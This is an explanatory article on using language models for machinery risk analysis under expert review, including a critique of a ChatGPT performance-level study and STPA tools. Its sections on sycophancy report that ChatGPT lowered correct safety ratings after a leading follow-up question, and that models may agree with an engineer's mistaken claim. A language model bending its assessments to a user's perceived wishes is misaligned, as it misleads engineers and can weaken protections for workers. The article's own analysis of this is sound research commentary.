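# Human-in-the-loop oversight of risk analysis by language models, and the limits of expert feedback in safety engineering

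## Risk analysis, language models and how an expert's correction reaches the model

In risk analysis, safety engineers work out how a machine, a vehicle or a plant could hurt people, how badly, and how often. They have traditionally done this by hand, in meetings and spreadsheets, but some now have a large language model write the first version. These models are programs that have learned patterns from huge amounts of text and produce new text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A model can produce a long list of hazards for a packaging line in about a minute, but some entries may be wrong and some hazards may be missing. A person therefore usually reviews, corrects or approves the output before anyone relies on it, an arrangement called human-in-the-loop.

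In their April 2026 review, *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim give the person in the loop the job of refining the model's output and reducing errors in decisions. They present their scheme as a synthesis of earlier papers, not as a validated framework. Whether this arrangement reduces errors is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on what kind of error the model made and where the correction goes.

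### The steps, on one machine

For machinery, the method comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on safe machine design. ISO's *Safety of machinery* describes principles based on experience of design, use, incidents and accidents. The current edition dates from 2010; a draft of its replacement was open for comment until 14 September 2026, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN.

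In a risk analysis of a dough sheeter, a bakery machine that flattens dough between two counter-rotating steel rollers, the analyst first defines the limits of the system: what the machine is for, who works with it, where it stands and how long it should last. The limits also include misuse that the maker could have foreseen, such as a baker pushing in the last scrap of dough with two fingers. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), the annexes to a European proposal for machinery rules, attribute such misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour".

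The next step is to list the hazards across the phases of the machine's life, according to the summary of the standard in Genorma's *prEN ISO 12100*. The rollers can draw in a hand during work, or during cleaning, when the guard is off. The scraper blade can cut someone, and the motor can give a shock. The machine can tip while two people carry it, and someone can switch it on while a colleague clears a jam.

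For each hazard, the analyst estimates the risk by combining the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Crushed fingers are a severe and often permanent injury. Their likelihood depends on how often hands come near the rollers, how often something goes wrong there, and whether the baker could pull away in time. The analyst then decides whether the risk is acceptable or needs reducing.

European machinery rules, which Certifico reproduces, put protective measures in a fixed order. The manufacturer removes or reduces the hazard by design, then protects people against what remains, then informs users of the residual risk. On the sheeter, these measures could be a feed slot too narrow for a hand, a guard that stops the rollers when lifted, and a warning in the manual. If a protective measure relies on a control circuit, another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades the circuit's required reliability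 from a to e. The analyst then repeats the analysis, because a new guard can cause jams and people reach in to clear them.

Other industries ask similar questions in other formats. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no flow" or "more pressure", asking what could cause each deviation and what would follow. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start from individual parts, such as a bearing or valve, and ask how each could fail and how that would affect the rest of the system. A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event at the top down through AND and OR branches to the combinations of causes that could produce it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous for a person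 or computer to give, withhold or mistime, even if every part works as designed.

### Hallucination and thin domain knowledge

The expert who checks a model's draft is meant to correct two weaknesses. One is hallucination, plausible output that is false or has no support in the sources or the system described. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a research survey (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which add material that nobody can check against it. Suppose the engineer describes the sheeter as having an electric motor and no hydraulics. An entry about a bursting hydraulic hose is an intrinsic hallucination, and a careful reader will catch it by comparing it with the description. If the description doesn't mention where the emergency stop is, an entry that puts it out of the operator's reach is extrinsic.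 That entry may be true, but someone has to inspect the machine to find out.

Alansari and Luqman note that early language models often produced obvious nonsense, while the fluency of current ones makes their errors harder to spot. They also report that models hallucinate mainly when they write freely and less when they choose from a few fixed options. By that reasoning, a model is more likely to hallucinate when writing an open list of hazards than when rating severity on a four-step scale, though it can still choose the wrong rating.

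The other weakness is a lack of domain specificity. The model's output is too general for the system, or it uses a term in another field's sense. Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, gives a software example in its announcement *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A model that reads MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means the Model Context Protocol will search the web for the wrong thing, so a search tool doesn't correct the mistake. In hazard analysis, the model often gives advice that would suit any workshop, such as "wear protective gloves". Gloves can increase the danger near counter-rotating rollers, which can catch the fabric and pull the hand in.

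Models differ enormously in how often they guess when they lack a fact. The firm's test for this, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, has models answer without tools. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

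incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, where a partial answer or an admission of ignorance was possible. The figures below come from the same page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

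| Model and effort setting | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | – | 55% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | – | 59% | – |

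For a reviewer checking a draft, the last column matters at least as much as the rate. Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, yet it produces fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because it answers more questions correctly. Argon gets only two in a hundred wrong and leaves about fifty unanswered or partly answered. The test does not measure hazard analysis, but if the pattern carried over, a reviewer of Argon's draft would have little to delete and a lot to add.

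The rates also change with settings and releases. Carbon's rate drops from 11% to 4% at medium effort. In October Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 50%, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out at 59%, both at maximum effort. A firm that has checked its workflow with one model would be unwise to assume the result holds for the next one.

### Four routes for a correction

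Once the expert has found a mistake, the correction can travel by one of four routes, and each leaves it in a different place.

| What happens | Where the correction ends up | Who benefits | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert edits the document | In the document | Readers of that document | As long as the document is in use |
| The expert re-prompts in the same conversation | In the transcript | That user, on that task | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the model's input |
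| A program stores the correction and retrieves it later | In a searchable store | Everyone whose prompts draw on the store | Until someone deletes it, even across a change of model |
| Engineers retrain the model on it | In the model's weights | Every user of that version | Until another version replaces it |

Editing the document is the most dependable way to correct an analysis, but it doesn't change the model. If the expert deletes the hydraulic hose, it stays deleted in that document, but the same model may well include it again in next month's analysis of a similar machine. The parts of a risk analysis also depend on one another, so an expert who raises the severity of the roller hazard in one row but forgets to update the protective measure and the safety requirement that follow from it leaves the document inconsistent.

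Re-prompting leaves the model to apply the correction throughout the table. The expert types that the machine has no hydraulics and asks for a revision, and the program feeds the whole conversation, including the correction, to the model as input for its next answer. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, do not change. The new answer may remove the hose from every row, but the model may also rewrite the whole table and change rows that were right, so the expert has to reread everything or run a comparison of the two versions.

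The expert can also be mistaken. Alansari and Luqman mention that models may modify information to fit the perceived intent of the input. If an engineer insists that the guard makes cleaning safe, the model may agree and revise the table to match, even though the guard is off during cleaning.

An expert's correction can also lose detail in a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a conversation exceeds that limit, the software may compress the earlier part into a summary. Each compression can drop details such as why a fix failed or how a component works, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. To address this in its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI lets the model keep notes across windows and search the older windows. The page is concerned with programming, but safety corrections contain many such details. If an expert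 writes "Do not rely on the guard here, because cleaners remove it" and the summary omits the reason, the correction is of little use.

A program can save an expert's correction for use in later sessions, ideally with a note of the machine and hazard it concerned. On a later job, the program searches the saved corrections for those that resemble the new task and adds the best matches to the prompt. A warning about gloves and rollers, for example, is then in the model's input before it starts the analysis. Anyone with access can read, amend or delete a saved correction.

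The weak points are the search and the store. A search for "laminating press" may miss a comment filed under "dough sheeter", although the rollers trap hands in the same way. It may also bring a reassuring comment about a slow, hand-cranked roller into the analysis of a fast one. Alansari and Luqman call retrieval-based hallucination detection extremely sensitive to the quality of the external knowledge. The same is probably true of a store of expert comments, where one expert's misjudgement can reach every colleague's next draft.

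Retraining changes the model itself. Engineers collect drafts with their corrected versions and adjust the weights until the model's output moves closer to the corrections. After that, nobody has to look up the corrections when the model is used. But retraining generally needs many corrections, whereas the other routes can work with one, and nobody can later delete a single bad comment from the model. Training on one plant's habits may also worsen the output for a different plant. A firm that rents a model from a large supplier may be unable to retrain it, or may have to repeat the work when the supplier withdraws that version.

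In their survey, Alansari and Luqman group remedies for hallucination into four families. Three correspond to re-prompting, retrieval and retraining, and the fourth covers techniques that make the model reason in steps or check its own answers. They conclude that no single approach eliminates hallucination, and they favour combining approaches.

### Errors on the page and hazards that are missing from it

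All four routes begin with something the expert noticed. While reading the analysis, the expert can notice false entries, such as a hose that doesn't exist, a severity rating that is too low, or a guard on the wrong side. But a real hazard that was left out isn't on the page, so to find it the expert has to redo part of the analysis from the beginning. People who already have a finished list tend to search less beyond it, which is a form of automation bias.

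A fixed format can expose omissions, but only those its designer foresaw. For example, an empty "reverse flow" row in a HAZOP worksheet shows a gap that a free-form list would hide.

A buyer also can't count on better models to leave less out. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' overall index in November 2026, but it fell 14 points on a test of questions about software code, and Artificial Analysis found it more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts. This shows that a model can score higher overall and still omit more, although the test had nothing to do with machine hazards.

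Two standard measures, precision and recall, separate the two kinds of failure. Precision is the share of listed entries that are correct, and recall is the share of real hazards that the list contains. Suppose the dough sheeter has ten real hazards and the model lists eight entries, six of them real and two invented (the hydraulic hose and a laser). Precision is then 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

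The expert now strikes out the two inventions. Precision rises to 6/6, or 100%, and recall stays at 60%. Many studies combine the two measures in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision rises from 67% to 75%, although the list covers no more hazards than before. Recall rises only if the expert adds a missing hazard. If she adds that a colleague could start the rollers while someone clears a jam, recall rises to 7/10.

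Researchers can calculate recall because they have a reference answer, usually a list that other experts drew up. An engineer at work doesn't have one, so she can check precision line by line but can't tell whether her six hazards are most of the total or half of it. The reference answer may also be incomplete. If the sheeter has an eleventh hazard that none of the experts thought of, the model's true recall is 6/11, about 55%, but the researchers will still report 60%. Precision and recall also count every hazard equally, so leaving out the crushed hand lowers recall by the same ten points as leaving out a scratch from a sharp edge.

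## ChatGPT and machine safety: four machines, two prompts each

Iyenghar (*Clever Hans in the Loop?*, 2025) tested expert re-prompting on four machines: a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a rotary printing press. ChatGPT drafted each risk analysis, safety engineers reviewed it, and ChatGPT then answered a second prompt. Iyenghar reports that after expert feedback, the results fully matched the reference answers for all four machines.

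ChatGPT's results look worse when the individual ratings are counted. It got six of seven right on the first prompt but only five on the second, which corrected one rating and made two correct ones wrong. The experts, who had the reference answers, corrected one of those two. Iyenghar reports no specific correction of the other.

### The risk graph and the reference answers

The seven ratings are required performance levels (PLr). Each applies to a safety function, which is an action the control system takes to protect people, such as stopping a gate when its edge touches someone. The level limits how often that function may fail dangerously. Under ISO 13849-1, a function at level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and a function at level c less than three. An analyst who writes c where d is required therefore allows the manufacturer to build a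 less reliable safety function.

Iyenghar took the reference answers from a guide by the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain how to apply the standard and work through the same four machines in an annex. They use a risk graph, which reduces the rating to three questions with two possible answers each:

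- Severity (S): S1 is a slight, normally reversible injury. S2 is a serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
- Exposure (F): F2 applies if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise the answer is F1.
- Avoidance (P): P1 means that a person can escape the harm under certain conditions. P2 means that escape is scarcely possible.

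The eight combinations lead to five levels.

| | Escape possible (P1) | Escape scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure (S1, F1) | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure (S1, F2) | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure (S2, F1) | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure (S2, F2) | d | e |

In the table, the result starts at a and rises two levels for S2, one for F2 and one for P2. Changing the answer on exposure or avoidance therefore always moves the result by one level.

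For the gate, Hauke and colleagues reason that the closing wing can crush someone fatally (S2), that people are in its way rarely and briefly (F1), and that they can normally step clear (P1). These ratings give level c. They add that the same function needs level d on a fast-moving gate because people can't get away in time.

The transport vehicle may carry a load of several tons (S2) along paths that people use all the time (F2), but it travels at only 3 to 5 km/h, so a pedestrian can usually step aside (P1). These ratings give a required performance level of d.

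On the weaving machine, the danger is between the reed, a comb that beats the thread into the cloth, and the temple, which keeps the cloth stretched. If the machine restarted while an operator was reaching in to reconnect a broken thread, it could crush the operator's fingers (S2). Operators rarely reach in (F1) but would have almost no chance to pull back (P2), so the required performance level is again d. The safety function is "safe torque off", which cuts the energy that could turn the motors.

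The printing press has three safety functions, which protect people doing maintenance near its counter-rotating cylinders. Opening the guard door brakes the cylinders to a stop. While the door is open, the cylinders can turn only at limited speed, and only while someone holds down an inching button. Entrapment causes severe injuries (S2), and maintenance is infrequent (F1). Nobody can pull away at production speed (P2), so the brake and the speed limit both require performance level d. The inching button is used only after the brake has stopped the press and the speed limit is active. The operator can then predict the movement and avoid it (P1), so Hauke and colleagues assign the button performance level c.

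Product standards confirm the levels for the gate, the vehicle and the weaving machine, but not for the press. Its standard, EN 1010-1, requires level d for the inching button, and Hauke and colleagues regret that the standard gives no credit for the other two functions. Their argument is reasonable, but DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview by the same institute, describes the risk graph as a method for cases where no product standard sets the level. A manufacturer who follows EN 1010-1 would therefore need d, while Iyenghar's study marks c as correct. Iyenghar calls the c rating consistent with EN 1010-1 in the same sentence that gives the standard's level as d. The expert panel approved the press results as consistent with industry standards, so the reviewers seem to have missed this conflict too.

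### Seven steps and three feedback loops

Iyenghar's workflow has seven steps. An expert defines the scope, then gathers documents and writes the prompt. ChatGPT lists the hazards and estimates the risks, and the experts record its answers. They then review the answers and, if satisfied, give final approval.

Three loops lead back from the review:

- If the documents or the prompt were inadequate, the experts rewrite them.
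- If hazards are missing or wrong, the experts return to hazard identification with more context or additional scenarios.
- If the estimates of severity, exposure or avoidance look wrong, they return to risk estimation.

Only the loop for missing hazards could deal with omissions, but Iyenghar names no hazard that the experts had to add in the four case studies. The second prompt for each machine concerned protective measures and their effect on the ratings. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether experts notice what a draft leaves out.

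Iyenghar used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4-Turbo, because any safety consultant could have used it. Other ChatGPT models performed slightly differently on the same prompts, but Iyenghar doesn't report the figures. GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, so its error rate matters less today than the design of the test.

The panel consisted of colleagues from innotec, the safety consultancy that employs Iyenghar. The study doesn't state how many took part or how far they agreed with one another. *AI-Assisted Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* credits innotec's former chief executive with introducing Iyenghar, in 2021–2022, to the idea of estimating the PLr with AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the panel gave the outputs average scores of 4.7 for accuracy, 4.6 for completeness, 4.8 for usability and 4.95 for time efficiency. The scores may be sincere, but the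 panelists were grading a colleague's method and already knew the right answers.

### Before and after the second prompt

For each machine, the first prompt asked ChatGPT for all hazards in operation, maintenance and malfunction, specified which hazards to focus on, and requested risk estimates, safety functions and a PLr. The second prompt named two or three protective measures and asked ChatGPT to judge how well they worked, reassess the remaining risk and summarise the effect on the performance levels.

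| Safety function or hazard | Reference | After first prompt | After second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, crushing | c | d | c |
| Gate, shearing | c | c | c |
| Weaving machine, unexpected restart | d | d | d |
| Vehicle, collision with a person | d | d | c |
| Press, brake | d | d | d |
| Press, speed limit | d | d | c |
| Press, inching button | c | c | c |
| Ratings that match | | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

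ChatGPT first rated the gate's crushing hazard d, one level too high. Iyenghar suspects that the severity of the hazard was the reason. This is unlikely, because the graph has only two grades of severity and the reference answer already uses the higher one, S2. With S2, a rating of d requires either frequent exposure or poor chances of escape. Poor chances of escape would be the right answer for a fast gate, and the prompt didn't give the gate's speed, so ChatGPT may have assumed a faster gate than the experts did.

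In their prompt, the experts named pressure-sensitive edges and obstruction detection and asked how these affected the ratings. They did not make the obvious correction, which was to tell the model that the gate closes slowly enough for a person to step away. ChatGPT lowered its rating for the crushing hazard to c, which matched the expected rating.

ChatGPT gave the weaving machine the correct rating, d, in both answers. It first suggested interlocks, emergency stops and redundant circuits, but not safe torque off. The second prompt mentioned safe torque off by name, and ChatGPT then included it in the revised answer. Iyenghar counts this as alignment through expert refinement, although the experts had effectively given ChatGPT the answer.

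ChatGPT's first rating for the vehicle, d, was also right. In response to a second prompt about better obstacle detection, interlocks for safe starting and emergency stops, ChatGPT lowered the rating to c. The experts changed it back to d during final validation. In the study's summary, Iyenghar writes that the second prompt led to a more accurate assessment, which contradicts her own account of the case.

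On the press, all three ratings from the first prompt matched. The second prompt listed enhanced braking, energy isolation devices and lockout/tagout, a procedure in which workers lock a machine's power supply off and attach a warning tag. ChatGPT then lowered its rating for the speed limit from d to c, and accuracy fell from 100% to 67%. Iyenghar reports that the experts validated the final press ratings, but doesn't describe anyone changing the speed limit rating back to d.

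Each of the three changes lowered the rating by one level. The second prompts were all questions, in nearly the same words, about how protective measures affect the required level. None identified a particular rating as wrong or explained why. Such a question encourages a lower rating, which helps when the first rating was too high, as it was for the gate, but introduces an error when the first rating was already right.

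Iyenghar sensibly concludes from the press case that experts should add such prompts only when absolutely necessary, because extra prompts can disturb estimates that already match the reference. But an engineer analysing a new machine has no reference, so she can't know from the outset which ratings to leave alone.

### Should a protective measure lower its own requirement?

The second prompts are also based on a doubtful idea of what a PLr is. Hauke and colleagues tell the analyst to begin with a machine on which "no protective measures have as yet been taken". The analyst rates each safety function without counting the risk reduction that function will provide. The resulting PLr is a target. Engineers then design the function, calculate the performance level it achieves, and check that this level is at least as high as the PLr.

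The gate shows why the order matters. If the analyst assumes that the pressure-sensitive edge works and stops the gate before it crushes anyone, the remaining risk looks small and a low PLr seems enough. But a low PLr permits an edge that fails more often, and each failure exposes people to the original danger again. The edge's required reliability therefore depends on the danger the gate would pose without it. DGUV explains that in the 2023 edition of the standard, the PLr is part of a written specification that someone must review before design begins.

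Under ISO 12100, analysts assess the remaining risk after they add a protective measure, so the experts were right to ask ChatGPT about that risk. They were wrong to ask it to revise the PLr at the same time. For the gate, the vehicle and the weaving machine, the measures in the prompt included the function that the PLr was for (the pressure-sensitive edge, obstacle detection and safe torque off, respectively).

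Iyenghar reads the reference values differently, as describing the situation after risk reduction, with the safety functions in place. The press example partly supports this reading, since its inching button gets a PLr of c only because the brake and the speed limit are already working. Hauke and colleagues explicitly allow an analyst setting a PLr to count other safety functions, or independent technical measures such as a mechanical guard, but not the function being rated. In their examples, the gate, the vehicle and the weaving machine have only one safety function each, so there is no other function to count.

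This rule also doesn't justify the lower rating for the press's speed limit. An analyst may assume that the brake has already stopped the cylinders, but Hauke and colleagues still arrive at d. The likely reason is that maintenance staff then move the cylinders under power, and if the speed limit failed, the cylinders could speed up while someone's hands were nearby. Isolating the energy supply would remove that danger, but it would also prevent the inching that the work requires.

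An analyst may lower a PLr by one level if a hazardous event is improbable, for example because similar machines have a good accident record. The 2023 edition requires the analyst to justify and document the decision. The second prompts contained no evidence that the hazardous events were improbable. Hauke and colleagues also note that the committees that wrote the product standards for the gate, the vehicle and the weaving machine evidently saw no reason to depart from the graph's result.

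Iyenghar's follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), supports the stricter reading. It describes the result of the risk graph as "the level of risk without protection from the safety system".

The request to reassess the PLr was therefore a mistake, at least for the three machines with one safety function. ChatGPT gave the gate the right PLr, c, for the wrong reason. The gate needs only c because people can step out of its way, not because it has a pressure-sensitive edge. ChatGPT applied the same faulty reasoning to the vehicle and got the wrong PLr. The experts noticed that error, but they asked ChatGPT much the same question about all four machines, which suggests that they didn't notice the mistake in the question.

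### Complete agreement, by design

Iyenghar states explicitly that experts compare the output with the reference answers, give feedback on each discrepancy, and repeat until the two match perfectly. Under this stopping rule, any process that eventually stops will score 100%. Even a program that picked one of the five levels at random would reach that score, after an average of five tries per rating.

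The number of rounds would be more informative, and Iyenghar reports that two were enough. But the vehicle reached its final rating only because the experts overruled the model. The experts already knew the answers and corrected the document until agreement was complete, so we can't use that agreement to predict how accurate a document will be when nobody knows the answers. For the same reason, the study's claim to outperform earlier conversational hazard analyses with ChatGPT doesn't compare like with like.

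The prompts also gave away much of what the study credits ChatGPT with finding, a problem AI evaluators call leakage. The gate prompt told ChatGPT to look at crushing and shearing near the closed position, the two reference hazards, and suggested pressure-sensitive edges that stop the gate when they meet an obstacle. The weaving prompt mentioned crushing between the reed and the temple after an unexpected restart, and the vehicle prompt mentioned collisions in areas where people work. The press prompt named entrapment between the cylinders and listed all three reference functions: the brake, the speed limit and the inching button. Iyenghar reports that ChatGPT "successfully identified" the hazards and recommended matching functions. A fairer test would have described only the machine and left ChatGPT to identify the hazards and safety functions.

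The prompts didn't reveal the performance levels, so the six correct first ratings are stronger evidence. But Hauke and colleagues' guide has been freely available online in English since 2019, and GPT-4-Turbo's training data ran to October 2023, so the model could have seen these examples with their answers. A test on four published textbook cases can't rule out that memory helped.

Several of the printed figures don't add up either:

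- For the gate, Iyenghar calculates an average deviation of 0.67 levels from one rating that was one level off and one that was correct. The average is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5.
- The gate's initial accuracy appears both as 50% and as 33%, "one out of three hazards", although the calculation covers two. A third hazard, also rated one level off, would explain both the 33% and the 0.67, but the study doesn't describe one.
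- Initial accuracy for the four cases was 50%, 100%, 75% and 100%. That averages 81%, not the reported 85%.
- For the vehicle, Iyenghar reports that ChatGPT covered 90% of the hazards listed in the reference guide. The guide's example deals with a single hazard, collision, so coverage could only be 0% or 100%.

Correcting these small errors wouldn't change the overall result, but they show that the percentages are less precise than they look. The initial accuracy of 75% for the vehicle has a similar problem, because the guide gives a reference level for only one of the four hazards ChatGPT listed.

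The advice on prompt length has an even weaker basis. Iyenghar reports a correlation of 0.85 between the length of the first prompt and the experts' accuracy score, based on four data points, and concludes that longer first prompts improve accuracy. The printed lengths and scores are 113 words and 4.7 for the gate, 119 and 4.5 for the vehicle, and 149 and 4.8 for the press. The weaving machine scored 4.8, and the reported average length implies a prompt of 118 words. These figures give a correlation of about 0.42. The positive trend depends on the press, without which the correlation is about −0.34.

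Even if the correlation of 0.85 were correct, it would be weak evidence, because with four data points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The press prompt was also the longest partly because it listed the three safety functions. If the prompt did produce a better answer, the answers it already contained are a more likely cause than its length.

### Time saved, extra hazards and one dangerous error caught

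The study's evidence that ChatGPT saves time is stronger. Iyenghar puts the gate analysis at 30 minutes with ChatGPT, compared with an hour by hand, and the vehicle analysis at about 35 minutes, compared with 90. She reports that ChatGPT halved the time for the weaving machine, but gives no figure for the press. She estimates an overall time saving of 30–60%.

These numbers are plausible for producing a first draft, but they are estimates. Iyenghar didn't time two groups of engineers on the same task. He also defines time efficiency by comparing how long ChatGPT takes to produce its output with how long experts take to do the work manually, and he doesn't mention how long the review took. A further calculation, in which a project with 40 hazards takes 20 hours instead of 50 and saves €3,000, is hypothetical. If experts had to redo each rating to check it properly, much of that saving could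 disappear.

ChatGPT also listed hazards beyond the reference answers. For the press, it added flying debris, chemical exposure and the unexpected release of energy. For the vehicle, it added collisions with other vehicles and risks from handling loads, and it suggested ways to secure the load. Each of the guide's examples concentrates on a particular danger zone and is not meant as a complete hazard list. A full analysis under ISO 12100 would need entries like these, and an engineer could easily forget one late in a long session.

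The number of useless or false entries that came with them is unknown. Iyenghar includes hallucination among the weaknesses that expert review overcomes, but none of the four accounts describes an expert removing an invented hazard. All the documented errors are wrong ratings, except the initial omission of safe torque off.

The experts did catch one important error. ChatGPT's revised rating would have allowed a less reliable stop on a vehicle that carries tons of material among pedestrians, and a company that pasted the second answer into its documents without review would have had a dangerous specification. But the experts' own prompt had triggered the error, so the case supports final review by a person more than it supports this kind of feedback. Iyenghar deserves credit for printing the prompts in full and reporting the ratings that got worse, since otherwise nobody outside the study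 could have known that the prompt triggered the error.

### Clever Hans and the questioner who knows the answer

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small, unintended movements by its questioners, who tensed up as it tapped and relaxed when it reached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, the horse usually failed.

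Iyenghar uses the story to warn that ChatGPT can sound intelligent without understanding, and proposes expert oversight as the remedy. Her research page says the study analyzes whether language models get correct answers "for the wrong internal reasons". But Pfungst's decisive test was to use a questioner who didn't know the answer, and the study has no equivalent. The experts wrote the hazards into the prompts, knew the correct levels and decided when to stop, so they were the source of the right answers, as Hans's questioners had been.

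The danger grows when a model tends to fit its answer to what the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT dropped two of its six correct ratings after a single follow-up question, although nobody had told it that they were wrong. Six ratings are far too few to establish a general rate. The model may also have simply followed the prompt, which asked it to take the protective measures into account. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could send some models the same leading question and others a neutral request to check the ratings, then compare how many correct ratings each group dropped. In either case, the engineer's phrasing changed the rating without making the machine any safer.

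Iyenghar's September 2025 follow-up is closer to Pfungst's test because no expert steered the models towards the answer. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, rated 200 hazard scenarios in five runs each. Half of the scenarios used the wording of the standards. A safety engineer wrote the other half in ordinary workplace language, with phrases such as "hands inside a nip area during setup", so the models had to work out severity, exposure and avoidance themselves.

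When the prompt included the rules of the risk graph, all six models rated at least 92% of the standard-style scenarios correctly. Without the rules, o3-mini got 45% right. When told to reason step by step without the rules, the models scored from 40% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 99% (GPT-5 mini). On the engineer's scenarios, several models got only 55–60% right without the rules, and adding the rules generally gave the best or close to the best result. The high scores on the standard-style scenarios warrant some caution because those descriptions state the three answers almost outright, so the model only has to look up the level.

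The follow-up shows that adding text to a prompt can make a good result worse. On the standard-style scenarios, o3-mini scored about 99% when given the rules and some similar examples, but its score fell sharply when the prompt also told it to reason step by step. The follow-up doesn't measure how often models back down when a user challenges them, because nobody replied to their answers.

The kind of text an expert adds therefore matters. In another test of hazard classification and PLr estimation, Iyenghar found that giving the model a role raised accuracy only from 24.2% to 25.8%, while retrieving relevant material raised it to 75.8%. For the gate, the most useful addition would have been a fact about the machine. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 gives five factors for judging avoidance, and according to DGUV any one of three is enough to justify P2: the danger develops too fast, there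 is no room to get away, or people can't perceive it. An expert who told ChatGPT how fast the gate closes and how much room there is beside it would have given it a reason to choose c that a colleague could check at the gate.

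## STPA with a language model: from conversation to fixed checkpoints

In Iyenghar's study, the engineers mostly worked on ratings for hazards that their own prompts had named. STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control, gives an expert more places to intervene, because each step in its search for hazards produces a list or diagram that can be checked before the next step starts. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways of splitting this procedure between an expert and a language model. At first, the expert asked a chatbot questions. In the newer tools, the expert reviews items that a program presents in a fixed order.

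### The four steps on a water heater

John Thomas, who co-wrote the method's main guide, the *STPA Handbook*, lists four steps in his tutorial *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024). The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and identifies loss scenarios. A water heater can illustrate these steps. The one in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) has a controller, a heater, a tank and a thermometer.

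The analyst starts with losses, such as a person being scalded, and then looks for hazards. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than most machine safety work does, as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. One example is water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C. A broken thermometer doesn't count as a hazard because it is only a possible cause.

The next step is the control structure, a diagram of which commands are sent and what information comes back. Here the controller sends an enable signal to the heater, and the thermometer reports the water temperature to the controller. The analyst then checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe.

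| Way of going wrong | The heater's enable signal | Can the water exceed 90 °C? |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller leaves the heater off while the water is cold | No |
| Provided | The controller turns the heater on while the water is already close to 90 °C | Yes |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller turns the heater on before hot water left in the tank has cooled | Yes |
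| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps the heater on after the water has reached the set temperature | Yes |

A complete entry has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and a link to the hazard. The "no" in the top row is correct only because the list contains a single hazard. Lukewarm water can breed legionella bacteria. If the analyst had listed that hazard in the first step, leaving the heater off would also be unsafe. A hazard missed in the first step can therefore lead to a wrong "not applicable" later, with no sign of doubt.

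Loss scenarios explain why an unsafe command might occur. The thermometer could fail, or it could work correctly but sit next to the cold inlet, so the controller gets a low reading and keeps heating.

The method's weakness is the amount of writing it requires. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with only five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. A language model can quickly write these entries, which are tedious for people to write by hand.

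### Asking the chatbot

In Diemert and Weber's Co-Hazard Analysis, the analyst describes a system to the model and asks it about possible causes of a hazard, but writes the analysis herself. Even a wrong answer can be useful, because it may expose an unstated assumption in the description.

They tried this with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on the simple heater and on two more complicated versions, which added valves and a second feedback loop. In all 78 questions, they asked whether a particular command, given too early (or too late, or not at all), could push the water above 90 °C. The two researchers classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

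| Heater | Answers with some useful text | Answers with an error | Incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 11% |
| Intermediate | 20 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 17% |
| Most complex | 25 of 44 | 29 of 44 | 36% |
| All | 50 of 78 (64%) | 46 of 78 (59%) | 27% |

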